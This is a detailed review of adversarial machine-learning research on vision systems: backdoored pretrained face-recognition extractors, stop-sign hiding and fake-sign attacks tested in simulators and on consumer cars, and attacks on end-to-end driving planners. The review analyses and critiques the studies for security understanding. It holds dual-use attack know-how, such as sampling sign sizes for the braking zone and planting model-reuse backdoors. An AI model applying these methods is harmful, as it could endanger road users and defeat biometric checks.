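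Neural networks that examine the same picture are likely to share weaknesses. Transfer attacks are possible because models are similar to one another, including those used as checks. Developers may also have built the checks and the main model on the same pretrained network.

An adaptive attacker also creates overlap deliberately. Let mᵢ(x) be the margin by which input x passes check i, negative if it fails. The attacker's problem becomes:

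maximise the smallest of m₁(x), m₂(x) and m₃(x)

At each step, the attacker adjusts the input to do better on the check that rejects it most firmly or is closest to rejecting it. The attack succeeds once the smallest margin is positive, meaning that every check accepts the input. An attacker with full knowledge of the checks can use the same gradient methods as against a single model, but the attack may still fail if no feasible input satisfies all the checks. For example, a mask that looks right to an ordinary camera could look wrong in infrared, so adding checks on different physical properties is more likely to help than using three networks that read the same pixels.

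Feedback can reduce the number of attempts an attacker needs even when the checks are independent. Suppose a system has three checks, each depends on a separate feature of the input, and each new version of a feature passes with probability 0.2. If the system reveals which checks failed, the attacker can keep the features that work and solve the checks one at a time, in about 5 + 5 + 5 = 15 attempts. If the system returned only "access denied", the same attacker would need about 125.

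Evtimov and colleagues recommend adding models that check one another, but they list whether more models increase the attacker's work as a research question. They observed that designers preferred to keep their systems obscure, which makes white-box attacks harder, but they still advise designers to plan for attackers who know the defences. By that standard, a designer can't claim 0.008 based on attacks that ignored two of the three checks.

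### Pretrained components an attacker has altered

All the attacks described so far start with models that no one has tampered with. But many developers download a pretrained network and adapt it, and Sens and colleagues found that 41% of the projects they studied load models from public collections. *Model-Reuse Attacks on Deep Learning Systems* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) examines what happens when an attacker alters such a network before the developer downloads it.

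One attack targets the feature extractor, the part of a system that turns an image into a list of numbers for a classifier to label. The attacker starts with a genuine extractor, a photograph that will serve as the trigger, and a photograph of the person to impersonate. An algorithm identifies the features that matter most for recognising each photograph. It then looks for parameters that, when changed, move the trigger's features towards the other person's while having little effect on that person's features. It adjusts only those parameters and repeats the process until the result is stable. The attacker does not need to know which classifier the developer will add or what data the developer will use to adapt the system.

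In the face recognition experiment, Ji and colleagues used a network trained to distinguish 2,622 people as the extractor. They added a classifier and retrained the whole system on pictures of 500 other people. The system then identified 97% of the trigger images as the person the attacker had chosen. Its accuracy on ordinary images differed from that of a clean system by only 0.3 percentage points, and the extractor's accuracy on its original task differed by 0.2 points. Training the same network repeatedly can produce differences that small by chance, so a developer who measures accuracy would have no reason to suspect a problem. A robust accuracy test would probably miss it too, because the test searches around ordinary test images and the trigger is unlikely to be near any of them.

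The 97% applies to particular image files. Ji and colleagues also added noise to the successful trigger images, and nearly all of the altered versions worked, but the researchers did not photograph the attacker's face again in a different pose or light. The result therefore applies more directly to someone who can upload or inject an image than to someone standing in front of a camera.

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a chosen pattern activates. *From Detection to Correction* (2025) describes face recognition backdoors that respond to makeup, hats or glasses. An attacker can also target the liveness check instead of the network that recognises the face. *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* (2025) describes how to do this by tampering with the check's training data.

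Ji and colleagues also tested whether using several models limits the effect of an altered one. Their steering system had three cameras, each with its own feature extractor, and combined the features to predict the steering wheel angle. With one altered extractor, the squared error on the trigger scene was 0.22, about 12 times the clean system's average of 0.018. With all three altered, it was 0.67. The two unaltered extractors did not cancel out the altered one's effect because the system merged the features without checking whether they agreed. The test used recorded images, so it doesn't establish that a car would leave the road.

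*Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* (2024) calls backdoors that require access to the training data "far from feasible", since attackers often know little about the deployed system. Part of that objection doesn't apply to an attacker who publishes an altered network, but the right organisation still has to install it. Retraining may also erase the backdoor. *A general approach to enhance the survivability of backdoor attacks* (2024) reports that, in one face recognition test, a simple backdoor worked 83% of the time at first, 11% after a defence that prunes the network and 3% after further training. The data included only 14 pictures of each person, which made the network unusually prone to forgetting, and the paper's purpose is to design backdoors that survive better. Survival evidently depends on the method and the data, so a developer can't rely on retraining alone.

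Inspecting a network for backdoors helps to some extent. In *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, Raj, Pal and Arora (2025) search a compromised network for the object that activates the backdoor, such as green sunglasses or a red hat. The correct object was among their method's top five candidates 74% of the time, compared with 56% for brute force. Adding random noise to the parameters is less promising. When Ji and colleagues tried it on a skin cancer classifier, the strongest noise reduced the attack's success rate only to 88% and lowered the classifier's accuracy by 7.5 points.

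Digital signatures can confirm that a downloaded network is the one its publisher released. Ji and colleagues note that converting a network from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers changes the file, so publishers might need to sign a version for each platform. A signature would protect against someone swapping the file in transit, but not against a publisher who altered the network before signing it.

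## From a missed stop sign to a car that fails to stop

A car whose camera takes 20 pictures a second has 20 chances a second to detect a stop sign. An attacker who wants the car to run the sign has to hide it for long enough, and over the right stretch of road. Wang and colleagues found that their simulated car stopped at every altered sign. They then worked out which stretch matters and designed new attacks for it.

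### Filming the signs

In the first part of the experiment, the team tested five pairings of a published attack with an object detector. None of the attacks came with source code, so the team rebuilt two of them and used sign images that the inventors of a third had shared. As a check, they repeated one attack's original outdoor test. The attack succeeded 61.0% of the time, close to the published 63.5%.

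The team printed full-size signs and filmed them with a phone on sunny days. Earlier studies had moved the camera straight towards the sign, but Wang and colleagues filmed along the driving direction with the sign at the roadside, as it would appear from a car. They divided the approach, from 45 m to 4 m, into nine stretches and measured the detection rate in each on at least 400 frames.

They then used these rates in a driving simulator. In each frame the simulator supplied the sign's true position, and the team's software deleted it at random, as often as the real detector had missed the sign at that distance. Ordinary driving software controlled the car, using a tracker, a planner from the Baidu Apollo project and a speed controller from openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. The car made 10 runs at each of 25, 30 and 35 mph, from varying starting positions.

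The five attacks hid the sign between 5.2% and 71.2% of the time, about 45% on average, but the car never crossed the stop line.

Misses at long range inflate these averages. YOLOv2, the older detector with the 71.2% average, also misses an ordinary sign 66.4% of the time. The attack therefore added only about five percentage points, nearly all of them within the last 10 m.

### Braking distance and the tracker

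A car travelling at speed v that brakes with constant deceleration a needs this distance to stop:

d = v² / 2a

At 30 mph (13.4 m/s), a car that brakes at 6 m/s² needs 15 m to stop. If it has not started braking by 15 m from the stop line, it will cross the line even if the detector finds the sign in every remaining frame, so an attacker gains nothing by hiding the sign at 8 m.

| Speed | Stopping distance at 6 m/s² | Stopping distance at 3.4 m/s² |
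|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 10 m | 18 m |
| 30 mph | 15 m | 26 m |
| 35 mph | 20 m | 36 m |

The attacks were weakest just before the car had to brake. One hid the sign from a newer detector, YOLOv3, in every frame beyond 25 m. But between 20 m and 15 m, the last stretch in which a car at 30 mph can still react, the detector found the sign in 90.4% of frames.

The tracker makes the attacker's job harder. In this study, it starts following an object after H consecutive detections and drops it after R consecutive misses. If the detector misses the sign with probability p in each frame, and the misses are independent, the probability that it misses all R frames in a given run is p^R. For an attack with p = 0.9, that probability is 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53 with R = 6, which is Apollo's setting, and 0.9⁴⁰ ≈ 0.015 with R = 40, a setting from a research tracker.

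A longer approach gives the attacker more chances to get a long enough run of misses. Over 12 frames, the chance of at least six misses in a row rises to 0.85. But longer runs take up more road. At 30 mph and 20 frames a second, the car covers 0.67 m per frame, so 40 frames take up 27 m. To make the tracker that requires 40 straight misses drop the sign before the car is 15 m away, the attacker has to prevent every detection from about 42 m onwards.

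Independence is a strong assumption, because misses share causes, such as the angle of the sun or a pattern that works well at one distance, and so tend to come in runs. In the extreme case, an attack that hides the sign completely in nine approaches out of ten and not at all in the tenth defeats both trackers with probability 0.9. Because each detection was deleted independently, the simulation can't show where real attacks lie between 0.015 and 0.9.

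The attacker can also stop the tracker from ever accepting the sign. With H = 4, the tracker needs four detections in a row. Against an attack with p = 0.9, the chance of that in any given four frames is 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. The attack is therefore very effective if it works from the moment the sign comes into view, but nearly useless once a 40-frame tracker has accepted the sign. This fits an earlier simulation in *SoK*, where attacks worked well at close range but the car still stopped because the tracker had already picked up the sign from farther away.

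An attacker who wants a car to stop for a false sign has the reverse problem, because the detector must find the sign early and keep finding it. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that a simulated car recognised its false stop sign from much farther away than it recognised earlier ones. The car stopped for the new sign in every trial but never for the earlier ones.

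### Attacks designed for the critical stretch

Wang and colleagues traced the failures to how attackers train their patterns. Attackers who use expectation over transformation usually choose the sign's size uniformly from a range. But a sign's height in the image is proportional to 1/D, where D is its distance, so if the car approaches at constant speed, the sign stays small for most of the approach and grows quickly at the end. The number of frames in which the sign has size s is proportional to 1/s².

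Over an approach from 45 m to 4 m, sampling sign sizes uniformly devotes about two-thirds of the training to sizes that the sign has only in the last 6 m. Those 6 m make up 15% of the approach, and by then the car can no longer stop.

The team sampled sizes in proportion to 1/s² and restricted training to distances between the braking distance and the farthest point at which the detector finds an ordinary sign. The restriction helps because a pattern that has to work at every size works less well at each. In a separate test, entirely in simulation, a pattern trained on a wide range of sizes hid the sign in 98.6% of frames at 4 to 5 m but in only 1.0% at 15 to 20 m. A pattern trained on a narrow range hid it in 6.7% of frames at 4 to 5 m and 81.1% at 15 to 20 m.

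The results against YOLOv2 show what the changes did on the printed signs:

| | Ordinary sign | Original attack | With new size sampling | With both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed at 5–10 m | 0% | 10.0% | 13.7% | 65.8% |
| Missed at 10–15 m | 28.7% | 23.8% | 51.2% | 88.0% |
| Missed at 15–20 m | 68.7% | 65.4% | 99.3% | 100% |
| Average over all distances | 66.4% | 71.2% | 74.2% | 87.8% |
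| Runs that crossed the line at 25 mph | 0% | 0% | 90% | 100% |

The new size sampling raised the average score by three points and the violation rate by 90 points. Nearly all of the attack's improvement came between 10 m and 20 m, just before a car at 25 mph has to brake. At 10 to 15 m the detection rate fell from 76% to 49%, which makes four detections in a row about six times less likely. Someone comparing only the average scores would have thought the two patterns almost equally dangerous.

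Across three attacks and the speeds the team could compare, the violation rate rose from zero to about 70%. Both changes were needed, since the new sampling alone raised the rate to 20% on average and the restricted range alone raised it to 28%.

These comparisons include only speeds at which the car always stopped when it wasn't under attack. For YOLOv2, that leaves only 25 mph, although the paper's first set of results also lists 30 and 35 mph as speeds without violations. The later selection makes more sense because a car at 35 mph needs slightly more than 20 m to stop, and YOLOv2 doesn't detect an ordinary sign from that far away. The car would probably run the sign even without an attack.

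The attack worked better at higher speeds. Against YOLOv5, a newer detector, the redesigned attack made the car run the stop sign in every trial at 35 mph and in 80% of trials at 30 mph. At 25 mph it failed at first, because it hid the sign in only about 4% of frames between 10 m and 15 m. The team then added a penalty on abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, which improved the pattern at close range, but the attack still succeeded in only one trial out of ten. A slower car gets closer to the sign before it has to brake, and attacks are generally weaker at close range. A lower speed limit therefore protects against this attack without any change to the detector.

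So the failure of the five earlier attacks was poor evidence that the car was safe. A red team that tried only those attacks would have approved a system that a modified version of them could defeat. The attacker needs to know roughly how far away the car starts to brake, which physics largely determines. But in this study the attacker also had the detector's parameters.

### Weaker brakes and pedestrians

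Some of the original attacks did cause violations under other conditions. Wang and colleagues reran the original YOLOv5 attack at 35 mph with three tracker settings and two braking strengths. It caused violations in 18% of runs on average, compared with 98% for the redesigned version. The original attack caused violations in 20% to 50% of runs, depending on the tracker, when the car braked at 3.4 m/s², and in none when it braked at 6 m/s².

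Some of the 18% may be due to the car's braking rate rather than the attack. At 3.4 m/s², a car going 35 mph has to start braking 36 m from the line, where YOLOv5 detects even an ordinary sign in only about a quarter of frames. The results for these settings don't include an unattacked car, so we can't tell how many of the violations would have happened without the attack.

The redesigned attack also defeated the 40-frame tracker in every run, even with the stronger brakes. The formula p^R doesn't explain this, because the attack hid the sign in about 98% of frames between 35 m and 20 m, and 0.98⁴⁰ is only 0.45. The tracker probably never got the four detections in a row that it needed to start tracking the sign.

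Hiding a pedestrian was easier than hiding a stop sign. Earlier researchers had designed a T-shirt pattern that makes detectors miss the person wearing it. In simulations by Wang and colleagues, the original pattern caused collisions in about 47% of runs on average, and a redesigned one in about 82%. The results varied widely with the detector and the speed. Against YOLOv5, the original shirt caused no collisions at 25 mph but caused them in 60% of runs at 35 mph. Against YOLOv2, it caused a collision in every run at 30 mph and above. Wang and colleagues again give no figure for a pedestrian in an ordinary shirt. Still, the claim that earlier attacks have no effect on the whole system holds for the stop signs in this experiment but not for attacks on detectors in general.

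It may not hold for all stop signs either. *Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) applied several older attacks to a stop sign in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. The car braked automatically once its detector found the sign. It stopped correctly for the ordinary sign, but braked too late for the altered ones and drove past them. Whether a given pattern works evidently depends as much on the rest of the car as on the detector.

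### When detection accuracy and safety come apart

Stop signs are an unusual case because the car has one object to find and one correct response. On an ordinary street, it has to find many objects, most of which don't affect where it goes. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Driving Safety in Vision-Based Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhang, Lou and colleagues (2021) measured how much an attack on detection changes a car's planned path. They used 600 recorded street scenes and two detectors, DSGN and Stereo R-CNN, which estimate the position and size of objects from a pair of cameras.

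For each scene, a planner had to find a path to a point 15 m ahead in the car's own lane or a neighbouring one. The study's main measure, the safe driving rate, is the share of scenes in which the planner finds a path that doesn't hit anything.

The first attack changed every pixel slightly. One step cut DSGN's average precision, a standard measure of detection accuracy, from 70.9% to 22.0% on the easiest category of objects, and three steps cut it almost to zero. But the safe driving rate hardly moved. For a change to the left lane, it fell from 87.7% to 86.9%.

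The second attack, a small printed pattern placed in the scene, had roughly the opposite effect on Stereo R-CNN. For a car staying in its lane, putting the pattern in the part of the image the car was heading towards reduced precision on the easiest objects from 56.5% to 47.8% and the safe driving rate from 95.3% to 54.7%.

The difference was where the false objects, or "ghosts", appeared. The pixel attack filled the scene with ghosts, but nearly all of them were at the roadside, outside the car's path. Zhang and colleagues suspected that the varied texture of verges and buildings was easier to turn into ghosts than plain asphalt. They tested this by replacing the roadside texture with road surface, and the ghosts disappeared. The printed pattern produced very few ghosts, so precision fell only slightly, but some of them appeared in the car's path.

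The fall to 54.7% is less alarming than it sounds, because the main change was that the planner found no path in 42.5% of scenes, up from 3.6%. The share of planned paths that ended in a collision rose only from 1.1% to 4.7%. A car that can't find a path will presumably stop, which may be dangerous on a fast road but is different from driving into something. That would be a success for an attacker who wants to block traffic, but might not be for one who wants a crash.

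The printed pattern had almost no effect on DSGN, whose safe driving rate in its own lane stayed at 95.8%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a part of the network that keeps the pattern's influence from spreading across the image. Their results suggest that the choice of model matters, but detection accuracy under attack doesn't show which model will keep the car safe, because it gives a false detection on the pavement the same weight as one in the lane.

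The experiment was open-loop. The planner received one scene at a time and the car never drove the planned path, so a ghost object that vanished a moment later would have counted as much as one that stayed.

### End-to-end driving models

Much recent work concerns end-to-end models, in which one network does the work of several stages. In practice, other code often runs after that network, so an attacker who causes the network to make a mistake may not change what the car does. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) ran closed-loop tests on three such systems from a public competition in CARLA. They left the systems' code unchanged and placed printed patterns in the simulated streets. The attacker knew the parameters of the network that processed the images but not the code around it.

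Patterns that made a car stop often worked on several systems. Steering a car out of its lane was harder because two kinds of ordinary code could override the network. One is the controller that converts the planned path into steering and throttle. The other, present in two of the three systems, is a rule that compares the planned path with the next GPS point on the route. If they diverge too far, the car steers towards the GPS point instead of following the planned path. The GPS rule checks direction, which may be why it hindered steering attacks more than stopping attacks. It also wouldn't prevent a car from driving straight past a stop sign, since that car is still on its route.

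*AD2* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) reports closed-loop tests of two more CARLA systems, Transfuser and Interfuser, which combine cameras with lidar. The attacks altered only the camera images, in three ways: blur like that which sound waves can cause in a stabilised camera, coloured strips like those electromagnetic interference can cause, and small pixel changes that add ghost objects. The first two imitate attacks on the sensor itself, but the researchers produced them in software. The attacker couldn't query the driving systems or see their parameters.

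The tests used the competition's driving score. This is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each offence, such as 0.6 for hitting a vehicle, 0.7 for running a red light and 0.8 for running a stop sign. Transfuser scored 100 without an attack. With blur in every frame, it had 11 collisions, ran three red lights and scored 0.13. With blur in one frame out of 11, or about twice a second, it had two collisions and scored 36.

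The other results follow a less clear pattern. With strong interference in every frame, Transfuser scored 0.26 because the car got stuck after 0.26% of the route, though it committed no offence. With the same interference in every fourth frame, it scored 100. Interfuser scored only 74 without an attack, because it drove so cautiously that it ran out of time, but it scored 100 in three of its nine runs under interference.

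Chance probably explains much of this. Sahu and colleagues give one result per setting on a single 1,130 m route, and they note that a slight change in one control command can alter how the surrounding traffic behaves for the rest of the drive. Both systems collapsed under continuous blur, and that effect is too large to dismiss, but a difference like that between 42 and 70 may be due to chance. The study recorded no stop-sign violations in any run, so it is also weak evidence about hidden signs.

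Interfuser generally lost less than Transfuser, which Sahu and colleagues attribute to a safety controller that limits what the network can command. They also trained a separate model to recognise attacked images, and it labelled all 4,450 test samples correctly. But they trained it on the same three attacks, assumed the attacker didn't know about it, and didn't connect it to the car, so this is also a model-level result. They leave what the car should do after an alarm to future work.

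Some newer planners have no such controller. Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026), in *Off the Rails*, attacked four planners that choose from a fixed list of candidate paths. A network scores each candidate and the planner returns the highest-scoring one, without any ordinary code checking whether that path would hit something. The attack changed each of the front camera's pixel values by at most 8 out of 255 and made the planners choose paths that led to collisions in 25.8% to 50.7% of scenarios.

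Two of the planners score each path for predicted collisions, but a network computes those scores from the same image features as the rest, so the attack can distort them too. The attack's design also resembles that of the redesigned stop signs. Bouzidi and colleagues pushed the model towards specific kinds of bad driving, such as speeding ahead or swerving off the road. This consistently did more harm than maximising the model's error in general with the same perturbation bound.

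These collision rates come from a benchmark that scores planned paths, not from closed-loop driving. The pixel attack also requires an attacker who can alter the camera feed inside the car, and each perturbation took one to two seconds to compute, which is far too slow for live video.

### What the simulations leave out

All the driving results in this section come from simulators or recorded scenes. Wang and colleagues used real footage to measure the detector, which removes one source of error, but they say the effect of their attacks on real cars is still unclear. Their detection rates come from a phone camera in sunshine. Rain, dusk or a dirty sign could weaken the pattern or make the ordinary sign harder to detect. Their car also relied on the camera alone. A second sensor or a map that marks the junction could stop the car when the detector fails. So could software that remembers signs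 for longer, which some production cars appear to have.

A pattern that fails in a fully simulated test may have failed because of the rendering. Wong and colleagues, for example, found that CARLA's daylight bleaches the colours of a printed pattern, and they had to correct for this when designing theirs. *Driving in Corner Case* (2025) tries to reduce this problem with a closed-loop platform that generates realistic camera images as the traffic changes. In its tests, the scores of end-to-end models dropped sharply when surrounding vehicles made dangerous but physically plausible manoeuvres. Nobody had altered the images to fool a model, so an attacker may be able to disrupt a system by driving dangerously near it, without a printed pattern.

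The braking formula also underestimates the stopping distance. It omits the software's reaction time, and a delay of 0.3 seconds adds 4 m at 30 mph. On a wet road, where the car can brake at only 3 m/s², the braking distance doubles to 30 m. Both effects move the critical stretch farther from the sign, where the sign is easier to hide.

A car that crosses the stop line will crash only if another road user is in the way, and the simulated stop-sign tests didn't measure how often that would happen.

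The number of runs also limits what a tester can conclude from seeing no violations. Ten runs without a violation are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true violation rate as high as 26%. That may be enough to rule out an attack on one car, but someone who alters a sign at a busy junction gets a new attempt with every car that passes. If 1,000 vulnerable cars pass in a day and each has a 1% chance of missing the sign, about ten of them will run it. A tester needs about 3,000 runs without a violation to show, with the same confidence, that the rate is below one in 1,000.

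## Tests of sign attacks on production cars

The redesigned stop signs in the earlier simulations worked well partly because the attacker had the detector's parameters. Car makers don't publish their models, so someone who puts a sticker on a real sign rarely has those parameters and has to rely on a transfer attack.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, measured how often sign attacks work on cars sold to the public. The study appeared at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS) in 2025. Ningfei Wang also led the earlier stop-sign simulations.

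### Thirty combinations on a car park roof

The team drove four car models with traffic sign recognition, which reads signs with a camera and shows them on the dashboard. The team estimates that its setup covers at least 33.2% of such systems sold in the United States in 2023.

The study used three published hiding and appearing attacks, RP2 (2018), SIB (2019) and FTE (2022), against stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs. The team built each attack on two substitute detectors, YOLOv5, which finds and labels objects in one pass, and Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions and then labels them. This produced six versions. The study reports 30 combinations, which is six versions on five pairs of car and sign, so evidently not every car read both signs.

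The tests took place on a rooftop car park on sunny afternoons, and the team used a light meter to keep the lighting similar. Each car started about 50 m from the sign and drove towards it at 5 mph, three times for each combination.

Two of the 30 combinations, both on the same car, succeeded in all three runs, and the other 28 never succeeded. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks. FTE's inventors had reported success on one commercial car, but Wang, Xie and colleagues found that the attack did not work on the cars they tested.

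The 6.67% is an average over combinations, and few people face that rate. An attacker targeting the one vulnerable model can use a version that worked on it every time, while the six versions tested on the other three cars all failed. An altered sign at a junction will fool only the vulnerable model as it drives past.

The 51.6% and 6.67% figures are also measured differently. The first comes from model-level rates, which are generally counted per frame, and the second from results for whole approaches to a sign. The figures could therefore differ even if a car used exactly the same detector as the laboratory, and the study found a feature of the cars that would widen the difference greatly.

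### A sign seen for one second

Wang, Xie and colleagues showed each car a sign for one second and then timed how long it stayed on the display. In three of the four cars, the sign stayed for at least 60 seconds and disappeared only after the car had passed the place where the sign had stood. They call this spatial memorisation because the system keeps the sign until the car passes a location, rather than for a fixed time.

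The more persistent tracker in the simulations dropped a sign after 40 missed frames, or two seconds at 20 frames a second. A car that retains a sign for 60 seconds would keep it for 1,200 frames at that rate. This long retention is useful because a lorry may block the view of a stop sign just before the junction, and the car must still stop.

An attack that hides a sign may fail if the car detects the sign for even one second at any point on its approach. A false sign may need to be detected for only one second, after which the car will remember it until it has driven past.

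### From segments to a whole approach

The study turns this into two measures. Divide the approach into n segments, and let aᵢ be the attack's success rate in segment i. For a hiding attack, aᵢ is the probability that the system misses the real sign in that segment. The attack works only if the system misses the sign in all of them, so if the segments are independent:

SysHA = a₁ × a₂ × … × aₙ

For an appearing attack, aᵢ is the probability that the system detects the false sign in segment i. The attack fails only if it fails everywhere, and the probability of that is (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) × … × (1 − aₙ). Therefore:

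SysAA = 1 − (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) × … × (1 − aₙ)

If an attack succeeds half the time in each of five segments, a test that averages over distance would score it at 50%, whether it hides a sign or makes a fake one appear. If the system keeps detected signs in memory, the hiding attack succeeds with probability 0.5⁵, or 3.1%, and the appearing attack with probability 1 − 0.5⁵, or 96.9%.

If a hiding attack and an appearing attack have the same success rate in each segment, hiding is never easier. SysHA is the product of the segment rates, so it is at most the lowest of them. SysAA is at least the highest segment rate, since the other segments can only add chances to succeed. The two measures are equal when there is only one segment, or when the attack always works or never does.

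The team used the measures to recalculate the success rates of three published attacks in the white-box setting. The rates fell from 56.8% to 6.6%, from 87.1% to 45.1% and from 47.5% to 5.2%. These must be hiding attacks, because SysAA can't be lower than the average over segments. The strongest attack kept about half its score, and the other two kept about a ninth. If the formula is right, an attack that is moderately successful frame by frame is close to useless against a car that stores the signs it has detected.

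The calculation assumes that the segments are independent, however, which is as doubtful here as it was for the tracker. If the attack succeeds or fails in all five segments together, hiding and appearing attacks both succeed half the time. SysHA also depends on how the tester divides the car's approach to the sign. If the tester uses the share of misleading frames as aᵢ and divides the same approach into ten segments instead of five, the share in each segment is still 50%, but SysHA drops from 3.1% to 0.1%. SysHA is therefore more convincing for ranking attacks measured in the same way than for predicting how many cars will miss a sign.

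The two measures also describe what the recognition system will report, which may differ from what the car will do. The redesigned YOLOv2 pattern had a success rate of 65.8% between 5 m and 10 m, so its SysHA can't be above that, yet the simulated car ran the sign every time at 25 mph. An attack counts as failed under SysHA if the sign appears on the dashboard three metres before the stop line, even though the car may still run the sign.

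### Whether memory explains the road results

Wang, Xie and colleagues describe spatial memorisation as a potential major factor in the low success rates. Their own road tests give this only limited support. If memorisation had been the main protection, the car without it should have been the easiest to hide a sign from, but no attack worked on that car. The only car on which any attack worked was one that memorised signs.

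Memory can't explain why an appearing attack fails, because it makes such attacks easier. If a car keeps a sign in memory after detecting it for one second, an attacker should only need to make it detect a false sign for that long.

A simpler explanation for most of the 28 failures is that the patterns did not transfer. They exploited YOLOv5 or Faster R-CNN, and the cars presumably run other networks, trained on other data and fed by other cameras. When aᵢ is near zero in every segment, the attack fails whether or not the system has memory. Memory matters for attacks that work some of the time. The road tests don't show whether any of the hiding attacks did, because the dashboard displays only the system's final output.

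One car without memory is a very small sample, and its detector may happen to be robust. A tester could partly separate the two explanations by parking the car at 5 m, 10 m, 15 m and so on from an altered sign, clearing its memory before each trial. If the car recognised the sign at every distance, the pattern didn't transfer. If it recognised the sign at some distances and missed it at others, memory would have compensated for the misses on a continuous drive.

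### Low speed, three runs and a dashboard icon

The low speed probably made hiding attacks look weaker than they would on a road. A car needs about 22 seconds to cover 50 m at 5 mph, but less than four at 30 mph. If one second of detection is enough for the car to store a sign, a hiding attack in these tests had to keep the sign hidden for about 22 seconds in a row instead of four. With a 50% success rate in each second, and again assuming independence, the attack would succeed in about one in four million approaches at 5 mph and one in 16 at 30 mph. The low speed should have helped appearing attacks, so their failure at 5 mph is stronger evidence that they would fail in traffic.

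Three runs are also too few to estimate the success rate of any one combination precisely. At 95% confidence, the true rate could be as high as 63% after no successes in three runs, or as low as 37% after three successes. Together, though, the 84 runs without a success make it unlikely that many of the 28 combinations work often, at least in bright sunshine on an empty roof.

The study recorded what the dashboard displayed and did not measure automatic braking. The effect of a false stop sign detection varies by car. In some cars it may only inform the driver, who can see that the road has no stop sign. In a car that drives itself, it could trigger braking unless a map or another sensor contradicts the camera.

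UC Irvine's press statement on the study (2025) is less careful about this. It says that the stickers can confuse "self-driving vehicles" and make them operate unpredictably and possibly dangerously. It also quotes a co-author on Waymo's robotaxis and Tesla's Autopilot, although the tests involved consumer cars and no car acted on a sign. It doesn't mention that 28 of the 30 combinations failed. It is right, however, that the attack is cheap. According to Wang, an attacker needs only Python, image processing libraries, a computer with a graphics card and a colour printer, so printing several versions would cost little.

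The cars are also anonymous. The team reported its findings to the makers and agreed not to identify the models. It published a list of five models, including one it had not tested, so that readers can't work out which car is which. This protects owners of the vulnerable car from copycats, but those owners can't find out that their car is vulnerable, and outsiders can't check whether a software update has fixed the fault. UC Irvine's statement includes no response from any maker.

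### A false sign that transferred

*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* reports a very different result from a later road test, in which an attack called DiffSign made two commercial cars display a false sign in 97% of runs. Wang and Qi Alfred Chen worked on both this paper and the NDSS study, so it isn't an independent replication. The cars are again anonymous and may not include any of the original four.

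One of the cars didn't recognise stop signs. The researchers therefore used a false 5 km/h speed limit and, on the other car, a false warning of children crossing. They placed the posters in front of the car or to the side and drove past ten times in each scenario, while someone in the back seat watched the display. After every run they moved the car away and made sure its memory was clear, a precaution the NDSS study had recommended. Otherwise, a car that had stored the false sign might have shown it again on the next run, and one success would have counted several times.

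DiffSign makes false stop signs with a text-to-image generator. The attacker describes a stop sign with something else, such as a ghost, in place of the lettering, then adjusts the picture until a known detector reports a stop sign. Older attacks adjust individual pixels, which tends to produce a pattern that works on one network. In a simulated comparison on eight detectors, a false stop sign made with SIB fooled the detector it was built on 98.6% of the time and the other seven between 0.5% and 20.4% of the time. A DiffSign sign fooled its own detector 82.2% of the time and the others between 42.0% and 100% of the time.

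The study says that the reasons DiffSign transfers between models are still poorly understood, but one of its experiments strongly suggests an explanation. When the researchers left only the lettering out of the description, people recognised a stop sign in 19% of the pictures and the detector found one in 82%. Detectors seem to depend mostly on shape and colour, which different networks have all learned from the same kind of sign. If so, DiffSign transfers because it looks a lot like a sign, whereas the older patterns depended on the peculiarities of one model.

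This attack is open to the objection Gilmer and colleagues raised about the knocked-over stop sign. An attacker who wants a car to detect a speed limit sign could put up a copy of a real one, without machine learning and presumably with at least as much success. The study argues that a picture resembling street art or an advertisement is less likely to break traffic rules or alert the authorities. This is a modest advantage for an attacker who wants the sign to stay up. Of 121 participants, 21% thought the DiffSign pictures showed a real sign, compared with 90% for genuine signs, and only 41% thought such pictures were likely to appear in daily life.

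DiffSign's 97% success rate for a false sign doesn't contradict the 6.67% rate for the older attacks. DiffSign used a pattern that transfers, and it also benefited from spatial memory if these cars have it. But its success undermines any claim that the NDSS result proves production cars are safe from printed patterns. The older attacks mostly failed on the cars tested, and a better attack appeared within about a year.

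The DiffSign results also show where SysAA can mislead. At night the false stop sign fooled YOLOv5 in 47.8% of frames, and the paper suggests that memory would raise this to 100% for the whole recognition system, but the cars were tested only on a sunny afternoon. Even where the formula gives 100%, the car may detect the sign too late to do much. Against YOLOv4 in sunshine, the false stop sign worked in every frame within 10 m, so SysAA is 100%, but it worked in only 44% of frames at 15–20 m, 32% at 20–25 m, and 17% at 25–30 m. A car at 30 mph can still stop before the sign from those three farther segments, and the formula gives about 68% for them alone.

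Carmakers would find it hard to filter out such pictures. The researchers tried three defences that look for adversarial patches. The most effective, NutNet, cut the attack's success rate to 44%, but it also cut the detection rate for genuine signs to 4%. NAPGuard left 97% of genuine signs detectable, but the attack still succeeded 83% of the time. The researchers suggest training detectors to rely more on lettering. An attacker would then have to put readable text on the false sign, and people would be more likely to notice it.

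### Other sign attacks since 2025

Much of the other recent work still does not test attacks on production cars. *The Outline of Deception* (2025), which places patches along a sign's edge, reports transfer rates of up to 74.0% among four standalone recognition networks. The NDSS tests are a reason to discount such figures, because the rate fell from 51.6% in the literature to 6.67% on the road.

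*The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) uses a rotating infrared display in front of the sign. Both networks tested read a 30 km/h sign correctly at every distance from 5 m to 20 m with the lights off, but often misread it with them on, for example as a 70 km/h limit or a ban on vehicles. The tests used a physical display, but the targets were image classifiers without a tracker or a memory. A filter over the camera lens could also block this attack, unlike one made with ink.

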